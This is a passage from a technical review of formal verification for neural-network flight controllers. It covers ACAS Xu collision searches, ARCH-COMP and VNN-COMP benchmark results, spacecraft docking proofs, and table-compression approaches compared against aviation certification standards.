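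The remaining question, whether the network ever continues the climb when the rule forbids it, is open-loop. A "no" guarantees closed-loop safety only because the rule comes from a proof about the aircraft's motion. The ten ACAS Xu properties have no such proof behind them. The square of v gives the specification a curved boundary, but most neural-network verifiers accept only flat ones. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore split the specification into simpler, approximate questions for an existing verifier, and reason exactly about the regions where the approximation leaves a possible counterexample.

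They proved unlimited-time safety for some scenarios with the vertical networks. In other scenarios the networks broke the rule, and the method listed all the regions where they did. Breaking such a rule does not always cause a collision, since the rule may be stricter than necessary. Applying the same approach to ACAS Xu would require a comparable rule for two aircraft moving in a horizontal plane. The collisions already found show that the existing networks could not satisfy such a rule from every starting point outside their range.

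The main results differ in what they vary and in which controller they cover:

| Work | Controller | What varies | Intruder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Five ACAS Xu networks, unaltered | Ownship's position in ten encounters | Flies straight | All ten safe |
| Backward search | All 45 ACAS Xu networks, with rounded inputs for proofs | Positions, headings and speeds | Flies straight | Collisions, also with unaltered networks; safe with rounded inputs for a fast ownship |
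| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS networks | Positions and headings at one pair of speeds | Turns within limits | Safe |
| Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer | Vertical networks | Whole regions of states, over unlimited time | Depends on the scenario | Some scenarios safe, others with counterexamples |

The ten safe encounters are consistent with the collisions because the unsafe flights can all start outside the ten starting sets. Most of the ten encounters start inside the networks' range, with speeds that leave the ownship room to escape.

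### From the prototype to the real system

According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, the aviation standards organisation RTCA developed ACAS Xu through its committee SC-147. Julian and Kochenderfer describe how the system sends its advisories to a remote pilot and mention test flights on NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana. The collisions described here happened only in simulation, with the prototype networks.

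The closed-loop models also give the networks a single exact state, whereas the fielded system averages scores over several possible states. Averaging might smooth out a sudden change of advisory when an intruder passes directly behind, or it might delay a necessary turn. Because the ten proofs and the counterexamples don't cover averaging, they don't establish whether the fielded system is safe.

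The counterexamples give ACAS Xu's engineers specific cases to test: a slow ownship with a fast intruder at the edge of the system's range, an intruder crossing directly behind, and a turn that brings the ownship back into a path it has already cleared. The quantised proof also suggests that a new system could round its inputs on board before passing them to the network, so that the proof would apply to the controller that flies. Rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse, but the method works for networks of any size and any activation function, because it only needs to run them. Sheikhi and Bak caution that it may not suit controllers with more inputs, since every additional input multiplies the number of grid points.

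## Spacecraft docking, aircraft taxiing and other flight-control benchmarks

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories, and the simplified aircraft in its closed-loop tests fly at constant speed in two dimensions. Most flight controllers command a force or torque that varies continuously, and the vehicle's motion follows nonlinear equations. Some controllers steer using camera images. Other benchmarks cover these cases, and some also require the vehicle to reach its target or settle there, which none of the ten ACAS Xu properties does.

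### The closed-loop competition

Many closed-loop tasks come from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems (those that combine continuous motion with abrupt switches). Its category for neural-network controllers, which ran for the eighth time in 2026, uses closed-loop tasks, unlike VNN-COMP, whose tasks are mostly open-loop. In most of the category's tasks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals, often every 0.1 seconds, and holds its command until the next reading.

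*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of this "friendly" competition without ranking the tools. All tools run on the same hardware, but each team tunes its own tool for each task. Closed-loop tasks still have no standard file format, and teams sometimes solve an altered version of a task. A result marked "verified" may therefore apply to a smaller starting set or a different kind of feedback than in the original task.

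Five of the 12 tasks involve aircraft or spacecraft. The others concern cars, carts, pendulums and a small robot.

| Task | State variables | Network | Activation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the previous advisory | Nine networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 neurons | ReLU | Stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of ten one-second steps |
| Airplane | 12 | 12 inputs and 6 outputs; layers not reported | Not reported | Keep the sideways position and three angles between −1 and 1 for 2 seconds |
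| Attitude control | 6 | 3 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Sigmoid | Do not enter a given box of states within 3 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Sigmoid | Bring the altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds and keep it there |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Tanh | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance for 40 seconds |

When commands are continuous, a verifier has to track how the command depends on the state. Suppose a craft's position x lies between −1 and 1, and the controller moves it by u = −x/2 at each step. The next position is x/2, so the range shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5]. A verifier that keeps only the range of u, also [−0.5, 0.5], must include every combination of x and u, and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. Its computed range grows at each step, even though x converges to zero from every starting position.

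The competing tools therefore track formulas as well as ranges. CROWN-Reach uses CROWN to compute linear bounds on the network's commands and combines these bounds with Taylor models, which describe the motion by a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the motion, while CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets.

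The 2026 results for the flight tasks were as follows. A dash means that the team reported no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | 3 variants hold, 5 violated | 3 hold, 5 violated | 2 hold, 2 violated | – |
| Airplane | Violated, 7 seconds | Violated, 6 seconds | Violated, 2 seconds | – |
| Attitude control | Holds, 5 seconds | Holds, 3 seconds | Holds, 7 seconds | Unclear |
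| Quadrotor | Holds, 33 seconds | Holds, 3,466 seconds | Unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |

The quadrotor benchmark best shows how the tools handle many variables. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, about a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions. Even the proofs for the full starting set cover only altitude, so the quadrotor might still drift sideways.

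The airplane task is easier because a single flight that crosses the limit is enough to disprove the safety property. In the worst starting state, the three velocity components and the three angles all equal 1. The plane then begins to move sideways at about 1.3 units per second, with the limit only one unit away, and JuliaReach's analysis showed that it crosses the limit within 0.7 seconds. The model is also simple, and its equations would fit any rigid body, because the controller directly sets three forces and three moments that already include the aerodynamic forces.

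Four of the five VerticalCAS violations can't be used to judge the networks, because no advisory could have met the requirement. In these variants the ownship is descending at 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second, with the intruder 129 to 133 feet below. From 129 feet, even an immediate pull upwards at the model's greatest acceleration would leave a gap of just under 100 feet after two seconds.

The attitude task concerns a rotating rigid body. Its requirement is weak because the body violates it only if all six state variables are in the forbidden box at once, so a proof does not show that the body turns to the right orientation. The result for immrax is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues list the requirement as violated in a table but describe it as verified in the text. The tool also models the controller as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so it analyses a different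 system.

The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 tasks and the same four tools, plus NNV, which did not take part in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues report that the four returning tools' answers barely changed. JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several tasks, but the ones Sasaki and colleagues list involve carts, pendulums and a car, and they report no comparable gain on the flight tasks. Docking remained unsolved.

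### Docking under a speed limit

The docking task involves two spacecraft. The chief is passive and stays at the origin, while the controller steers the deputy, which has a mass of 12 kilograms, towards it. The coordinates travel around the orbit with the chief, with x pointing away from Earth and y along the orbit. Close to the chief, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations approximate the deputy's motion:

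ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + Fₓ/m, ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m.

Here Fₓ and F_y are the thrusts, m is the mass, and n is the angular speed of the orbit, 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit in about 102 minutes. The terms with n make a deputy without thrust drift along a curve. These equations are linear, so the nonlinearity comes from the controller and from the speed limit:

√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²).

The limit is about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres, 0.22 at 10 metres and 0.20 at docking.

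In the ARCH-COMP version, x and y both start between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity component can be up to 0.28 metres per second in either direction. If the deputy starts at the closest position and highest speed, it moves at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. If it is also heading for the chief, it must start braking within about ten seconds.

A verifier therefore has very little room for error. CORA's reachable sets grew out of control, although the simulated flights looked stable. JuliaReach proved the property for initial velocities half as large, which leave a wide margin at the start.

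Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear safety requirement in the competition. The narrow starting margin is probably at least as important, because the speed limit is easy to approximate. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) replaces each vector length with its largest projection onto 400 evenly spaced directions, which makes the condition piecewise linear with an error of at most 0.003 percent.

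### Proving that the deputy approaches

The speed limit is a safety property (something bad must never happen), and docking is a liveness property (something good must eventually happen). A finite flight can disprove a safety property but not a liveness one, since a deputy that has not docked after an hour may still dock later.

One way to prove liveness is to divide the possible states into cells and draw an arrow from each cell to every cell the deputy can reach next. If the arrows form no loop and never leave the map, the deputy cannot wander forever. Mandal and colleagues tried this method and kept finding loops, even as they made the cells smaller. A loop may join pieces of different flights, so it does not prove that any deputy would really circle.

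They had more success with k-induction. Ordinary induction proves that a statement holds at every step by showing that it holds at the start and that each step preserves it. k-induction considers k steps at a time, which helps when progress is certain over several steps but not at each one.

For liveness, the proof needs a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. The obvious choice is the distance to the chief, measured as |x| + |y| so that a ReLU verifier can handle it exactly. But a deputy that starts out moving away has to slow down before it can turn round. Mandal and colleagues therefore require that, from every state and for some number k of steps, at least one of two quantities falls by more than a fixed amount ε:

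- the distance |x| + |y|
- the speed, measured as |ẋ| + |ẏ|.

A deputy that satisfies this condition must move closer at some point, because otherwise its speed would have to fall by more than ε again and again. If the speed started at 0.4 metres per second and ε were 0.01, it would be negative after 40 falls, which is impossible.

To check the condition, the program links k copies of the controller through the equations of motion and uses Marabou to search for a starting state that violates it. If Marabou finds one, the program tries a larger k. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the controller. Over twelve steps, a controller with 40 ReLUs produces 480 of them, and one with 512 neurons produces more than 6,000.

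### The first controller and its replacement

The first controller had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the deputy starts almost at rest, 0.74 metres from the chief, moves steadily away, and turns back only after many steps. This detour is too long for the proof, but it does not show that the controller fails to dock.

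Mandal and colleagues then trained a new controller that would be easier to verify. They reduced each hidden layer to 20 neurons, replaced tanh with ReLU, and started training flights within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150. They also removed total speed and the speed limit as separate inputs, to make irregular paths less likely.

The reward for approaching now used the same distance as the proof. If d is the current value of |x| + |y| and d′ the previous one, each step earns

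2(2^(−d/5) − 2^(−d′/5)) + 2(2^(−d/0.5) − 2^(−d′/0.5)).

The first half rewards progress over several metres, and the second half matters mainly in the last metre or so. Moving from 10.5 to 10 metres earns about 0.03, while moving from 1 to 0.5 metres earns about 0.62. The new controller flies almost directly towards the chief from the counterexample's starting point.

The check of the new controller covered positions up to 25 metres from the chief in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each. It began with 25 regions and split those that timed out, which gave 71. Marabou proved the condition in all 71. Half the regions took less than two seconds, and the slowest took 72 minutes. The largest k was 12 and the median was 3. Regions near the chief were the hardest.

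The proof does not establish that the deputy docks, because after coming closer it might stop or turn away again. Mandal and colleagues leave to future work the further condition that, once the deputy moves towards the chief, it must always get closer by a fixed amount within some number of steps. The proof also depends on the deputy staying within the range they checked. The check presumably leaves out the docking region, because a deputy at rest at the chief's position can't satisfy the condition they checked, as neither quantity can fall any further. The proof does not use the speed limit.

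A learned certificate can cover docking and the speed limit together. Here training produces a second network, V, which assigns a number to every state. For constants α > β and a positive ε, a verifier checks three conditions:

1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. V is at least α in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever V is at most β and the deputy has not docked, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

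A flight can never become unsafe, because V would have to rise from β to α. If the lowest value of V is γ, the deputy docks within (β − γ)/ε steps. Each condition covers at most one step, so errors do not build up as they do in reachable sets. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the training procedure adds it to the training data and retrains both networks.

Mandal and colleagues report that their earlier work used such certificates to guarantee both docking and the speed limit for controllers trained together with the certificates. The ARCH-COMP controller has no such certificate, so its verification task remains open.

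### Taxiing by camera

To verify an image-based controller, the specification has to define which images it covers. Nobody can write the set of all pictures that a camera might take two metres to the left of the centre line as limits on thousands of pixels. Ladner and colleagues describe a network for a taxiing aircraft that avoids this problem by replacing the camera with a second network. They trace the taxiing network to *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*.

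The replacement is the generator from a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). The generator learns to produce images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve by being trained against each other. The network is "conditional" because the generator also receives a description of what the image should show, in this case the taxiing aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. Two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, range from −0.8 to 0.8 and account for changes in the surroundings.

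Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network:

(p, θ, z₁, z₂) → image → command.

The image is now an intermediate layer in the joined network, which has about 203,000 parameters, roughly 15 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But it has only four inputs, few enough for a verifier to split their ranges.

A proof about this network covers every image that the generator produces within the chosen ranges, but a real camera may record others. If the training images contained no wet tarmac or low sun, the generator may never produce images of them, and the controller could fail in those conditions without contradicting the proof. The generator may also draw the centre line slightly out of place for a given p. Conversely, a counterexample may depend on an image that no camera would record. The verifier cannot measure any of these mismatches because it has no formula for real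 images.

Another VNN-COMP benchmark, also named cGAN, tests part of a generator's accuracy. The generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a discriminator estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the given distance. In 2026 the two best tools each solved 20 of the 21 instances, and 12 of the answers were violations. Either network could cause a violation, and a proof would show only that the two networks agree.

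### From the taxiing network to LinearizeNN

The taxiing network is the basis of VNN-COMP's LinearizeNN benchmark, which grew out of research on closed-loop verification. The idea is to divide the inputs x into regions and approximate the command y in each region by a linear formula Ax + b, with a margin for the error:

Ax + b + L ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + U.

A closed-loop analysis can then use the formula and its margin instead of the network, which makes it much easier to follow the aircraft from one step to the next. This is valid only if the network's output stays within that margin throughout the region, and each LinearizeNN instance checks this for one region.

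The condition compares the output with the input, which the older VNN-LIB format could not express. The benchmark's networks therefore pass the inputs through to the end, where an added linear layer computes y − Ax − b. The verifier can then check this difference against the fixed limits L and U.

In the 2026 competition, nine of the 12 tools listed for this benchmark solved all 60 instances, reporting that the property holds in 59 and is violated in one. One of the nine, SobolBox, relies on sampling, so its "holds" answers are not proofs, although they match the other eight tools' answers. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds without splitting, proved only 14 instances. Most instances therefore need more than simple bounds, but the benchmark no longer shows differences between the leading verifiers in how many instances they solve.

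The 59 proofs mean that a closed-loop analysis can safely use the linear formulas in those regions, but they do not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The violation means that one margin is too narrow, and is not evidence of dangerous steering. Widening that margin would fix the violation but make the reachable sets larger.

### Stability of a quadrotor

A stable controller brings the vehicle back to its target after a small disturbance. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after each step. This function is similar to the docking certificate but does not involve unsafe states. If V decreases throughout the region where V < c, a flight that starts in that region stays in it.

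VNN-COMP's LSNC-ReLU benchmark applies this to a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The closed loop contains the controller, V and the laws of motion, which would normally involve sines and cosines. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, replaced these laws with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so each step of the flight becomes part of one ReLU network with six inputs. Each instance checks the stability condition on a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

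The tools' scores differ far more on this benchmark than on LinearizeNN. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. Vibecheck, a new verifier whose developers wrote it with an AI coding assistant, also solved all 80. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT, a verifier that uses zonotopes, found eight, but neither proved any instances. α,β-CROWN may have had an advantage on its own team's benchmark, but Vibecheck's equal score shows that other tools can solve it too.

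The proofs apply to the imitated motion. They would carry over to the original equations only if V fell by more than the imitation error could raise it. This condition is hardest to meet close to the target, where V is near zero and can fall only slightly further.

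## Checking the networks against the original ACAS Xu tables

An aviation authority that already accepts the ACAS Xu tables would ask whether a neural network meant to replace them gives the same advisory in every situation. The ten properties cannot show this, because none of them refers to the tables and most cover only a small part of a network's input range. A network could satisfy all ten and still advise a left turn in thousands of situations where the tables advise a right turn. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) object that the properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard, and they use the tables themselves as the specification.

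A network can have high average agreement with the tables and still often disagree with them where they advise a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 benchmark networks with a set of ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables at 92 to 99 percent of the grid points where the tables give "clear of conflict", but at only 57 to 70 percent of those where the tables advise a turn. If 95 percent of the points called for "clear of conflict", a network with rates of 98 and 57 percent would still agree with the table at 96 percent of all points.

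These low rates probably overstate the loss from compression, because the networks seem to have been trained on a different table. The thinned prototype table has nine values of τ and 120 million points in total. Boniol and colleagues used tables with ten values of τ and about 90 million points for each of the five previous advisories. The single large network of Julian and colleagues matched 90 to 94 percent of the turns in the table it was trained on.

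### Safety nets

A safety net accepts that the network makes mistakes and stores the table's answer wherever one might occur. Damour and colleagues build it before the flight:

1. They cut the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values.
2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. A verifier finds every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the box.
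4. If the network's list includes an advisory that is missing from the table's list, they store the box together with its table entries.

In flight, a small program checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table entry; otherwise, it runs the network.

Damour and colleagues tried this with τ fixed at zero, the ownship at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414, which left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. DeepPoly, a verifier that computes linear bounds much as CROWN does, took about 15 minutes for each set of networks. Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet, then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly could not settle.

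Each stored box takes 24 bytes for its limits. For the networks from the Reluplex paper, the stored boxes filled 974 kilobytes, so there were about 40,600 of them, or 13 percent of the total. New networks trained for the purpose needed far fewer, but the published figures conflict. Damour and colleagues give about 4 kilobytes for each of two designs, whereas *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) quotes 162 and 39 kilobytes from the same work. Even 162 kilobytes would hold only about 2 percent of the boxes. The 2026 paper also quotes 122 megabytes for the networks in one of the designs. This is hard to explain, because a network of that shape takes about 53 kilobytes, so 122 megabytes would hold some 2,300 of them.

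Fixing the speeds made the job manageable. The table has 12 values for each speed, giving 11 intervals, so letting both speeds vary would multiply the number of boxes by 11 × 11 = 121. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need eight to ten months, and that would cover only τ = 0. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advice. But most of the collisions found in closed loop involved an ownship flying at less than 150 feet per second, far from the chosen speeds.

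The test is also loose along the boundaries between advisories. About 87 percent of the boxes have the same advisory at every corner, and the network must give that advisory throughout the box. The rest lie along the boundaries, and there the network may give any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box. A box would pass even if the network swapped two of them, advising "strong left" at the corner where the table has "clear of conflict" and the reverse at another corner.

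### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center replaced the proof over boxes with a simpler check. They ran each HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS network on every grid point and stored the points where its advisory was wrong. Both are open research systems, and the team released its code. The last row of the table is calculated from their grid sizes. One MiB is about 1.05 megabytes.

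| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

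A poor network needs more memory, but the output stays right because the stored points correct all the network's errors. Designers can therefore choose the network purely by size. Three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best, and ReLU did better than two newer activation functions, perhaps because the advisories change in sharp steps. For VerticalCAS, training the networks only to pick the advisory, rather than to learn all nine scores, cut the typical number of stored points at least tenfold, particularly with smaller networks. Christensen and colleagues suspect that many remaining errors in HorizontalCAS come from the jump between −180° and 180° in its two angles, which probably also caused one of the ACAS Xu collisions.

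They compare these totals with the 4 GiB (about 4,300 megabytes) that a table-based ACAS X needs, and report a saving of almost a thousandfold for HorizontalCAS. But HorizontalCAS is a far smaller system, with both speeds fixed at 200 feet per second. The safety nets accept only grid points and return only an advisory, so a plain list of advisories could replace them using less than half the memory for HorizontalCAS and about a sixth for VerticalCAS. Much of the excess comes from the general-purpose search structure, which takes about 280 bytes per stored point in VerticalCAS. A compact format would need 17 bytes, and they estimate this would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. The plain list could also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because half a byte can distinguish nine advisories.

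So at this scale the network saves no memory. It might save some at full scale, where a grid of similar fineness would have about 1.2 billion points per ACAS Xu network instead of 53,792. Christensen and colleagues did not build a safety net of that size, and they warn against reading their totals as estimates for a certified system.

The method also needs a complete table of right answers, so it could not be used for the rocket-landing controllers or the taxiing network, which have no such table.

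### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues dispense with the network and compress the table itself, using binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. Suppose an aircraft should turn if the intruder is closing in and is also either near or fast. A table of all the combinations has 2³ = 8 rows, and a full tree of questions has seven questions. The diagram needs three:

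| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the intruder closing in? | Go to 2 | Do not turn |
| 2. Is it near? | Turn | Go to 3 |
| 3. Is it fast? | Turn | Do not turn |

The diagram saves space by dropping questions that no longer matter and letting several paths share the same later questions. Its size also depends on the order of the questions. With "near" first, "closing in" second and "fast" third, the diagram needs four questions, because "closing in" leads to different places on the two paths and has to appear twice.

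For ACAS Xu, each question concerns one binary digit of a grid position. The five network inputs and τ take 30 digits in all, and there is a separate diagram for each previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues number the grid values in Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one digit. For example, 3 and 4 are 010 and 110 in Gray code, while in ordinary binary they are 011 and 100, which differ in all three digits. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so Gray code makes it easier for paths to merge. A program then searches for a good order of questions, which for one table cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The digits of τ were placed near the end of the order, which suggests that τ affects the advisory less than the other inputs do. If so, dividing the job among networks by τ may not have been the best choice.

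Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 megabytes for each table. Part of this reduction comes from discarding the scores. A plain list of advisories at three bits per point would need about 34 megabytes per table, so the diagrams are 12 to 19 times smaller than the simplest alternative that does the same job. They also reproduce the tables' advisories exactly. Boniol and colleagues turned the diagrams into C code and checked the code against every table entry.

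### The ten properties on the tables

A program can check a property on a diagram by combining that diagram with a second one for the property's inputs and a third for the forbidden advisories. If no path satisfies all three, the property holds at every grid point. Any path that does satisfy all three is a counterexample.

Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold on all five tables. Property 8 holds on the one table it concerns but fails on the corresponding network, which supports the view of Katz and colleagues that the network was at fault. Property 5 fails when the previous advisory was a weak or strong right turn, and property 7 fails when it was a weak turn in either direction. Properties 1 and 2 fail when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" or a strong turn in either direction.

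Boniol and colleagues conclude that the tables violate several properties that Reluplex had proved on networks, and ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the truth. Their results give less reason to doubt either than this conclusion suggests. Katz and colleagues wrote properties 5 and 7 for networks whose previous advisory is "clear of conflict", and both hold on the table for that advisory. They fail only for other previous advisories, which the properties don't cover. Properties 1 and 2 are conditions on scores, which the diagrams don't contain, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested some other condition instead.

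The check also covers very few points for some properties. If the table's 39 values for each angle are evenly spaced, they are about 9.5 degrees apart. Property 3 concerns intruders within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, so the check tests only one direction in that range, while a proof about a network covers all of it.

The diagrams can, however, easily handle conditions that link two inputs. Boniol and colleagues added a property for an intruder directly behind the ownship, flying in the same direction and no faster than the ownship. The system should advise "clear of conflict" in this case, and all five tables do. Separate limits on each speed cannot express "no faster", but star sets could, because they allow any linear condition.

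### Between the grid points

An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, and descriptions of the original system differ on what happens then. According to Boniol and colleagues, it uses the nearest grid point. Christensen and colleagues write that the original tables interpolate the scores between neighbouring points. The choice can change the advisory. Suppose the table has these costs at two neighbouring distances, and the lowest cost wins:

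| Distance, feet | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Strong left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If the system uses the nearest table point, it advises "strong left" up to 11,000 feet and "clear of conflict" beyond. If it interpolates, the costs at 11,000 feet are 5, 4 and 5, so "weak left" has the lowest cost there and everywhere from 10,800 to 11,200 feet. The box test of Damour and colleagues would reject a network that advised "weak left" in this interval, because that advisory does not have the lowest cost at either of the surrounding table points. A claim that a compressed system matches the table everywhere therefore has to state whether values between table points come from the nearest point or from interpolation.

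The three designs compare as follows. The memory figures count the whole system, divided by the number of grid points it covers.

| | Damour and colleagues | Christensen and colleagues | Boniol and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Network and stored boxes | Network and stored points | Decision diagrams |
| Tested on | ACAS Xu at τ = 0 and one pair of speeds | HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS | All five ACAS Xu tables |
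| At grid points | One of the advisories at the box's corners | Exact | Exact |
| Between grid points | One of the advisories at the box's corners | Nearest point | Nearest point |
| Memory per grid point | Published figures conflict | 19 and 51 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Scores | Estimated by the networks | Discarded | Discarded |

The memory comparison favours the diagrams partly because the ACAS Xu tables contain huge uniform regions of "clear of conflict". A fairer test would build diagrams for HorizontalCAS.

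The diagrams are also fast. On four small embedded computers, they took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, while the networks took 72 to 514. The slowest evaluation took 5.8 milliseconds for the diagrams and 16.4 for the networks. Some of the network timings are suspect, since the shortest one on a desktop, 9 nanoseconds, is too short for 13,000 multiplications. The safety nets of Christensen and colleagues averaged 20 and 46 microseconds on a powerful workstation. All of these times are short compared with the one second between decisions, but a system that has to evaluate hundreds of states in that second would benefit from the faster ones.

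The main argument for keeping a network is that it can supply the scores, which ACAS Xu averages over possible states and combines across intruders. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams handle only one intruder, and estimate that storing even the lowest cost would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. A safety net built from networks that output scores could still support this averaging and combining, but Christensen and colleagues gave this up to store fewer points. Even a network that outputs scores has been checked only for its advisory, and two sets of scores that rank the same advisory best can produce different advisories after averaging.

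### What aviation standards ask for

Standards for aviation software, chiefly DO-178C, expect developers to trace each part of a program back to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, say that training breaks this link because a machine develops the low-level design, and nobody can trace that design directly to functional needs. Their joint committee is drafting a standard for such components, to be used alongside the existing ones for software, hardware and whole systems. Its European number is ED-324, and its American number is ARP6983, where "ARP" indicates a recommended practice. Older papers call it AS6983.

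The ED-324 standard is a year behind schedule. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and an earlier version of the committee's web page, *WG-114*, gave the end of that year as the publication target. EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with separate documents on use cases and reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

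The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules at the same time. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Until then, developers work from an EASA concept paper. Its 2024 edition is the basis for *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for the rulemaking. EASA released a draft of the next edition in June 2026.

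One of the concept paper's objectives is to establish limits on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. The limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net removes the problem, because the network will only ever receive inputs that have already been checked. They also count this check as verification against the requirements, because the table is the requirement. The argument is sound for a system that rounds its inputs to the grid, but the match with the objectives is their own reading, and EASA has not approved such a system on this basis.

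*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) works the approach of Damour and colleagues into an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence. Gabreau and colleagues based the case on an early draft of the standard and caution that parts of the case may have to change.

Decision diagrams might avoid much of this because they involve no training. Their code would presumably fall under the ordinary software standards. It runs to about 1.5 million lines, but a program generates all of it, and the developer can test it on every table entry.

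### A faithful copy of an imperfect table

Whether a network matches the table is a separate question from whether it is safe. A network can disagree with the table harmlessly, for instance where two advisories have nearly equal scores, while an exact copy repeats every mistake in the original. The table's designers optimised it for a simplified model of how aircraft move and how often they turn, so its advice is only as good as that model. In *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, Perotto (2024) also criticises the table for forcing continuous measurements onto an artificial grid and handling only one intruder at a time.

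The backward search that found the closed-loop collisions could help show whether the table would have caused them too, because a table or decision diagram can directly supply the advisories the search needs. If the search covered every collision state and found no way to reach one, it would prove that the table and any exact copy of it avoid collisions, under the same assumptions about sensors and flight. If it found a collision, a safety net would reproduce it, and the designers would have to correct the table before compressing it.
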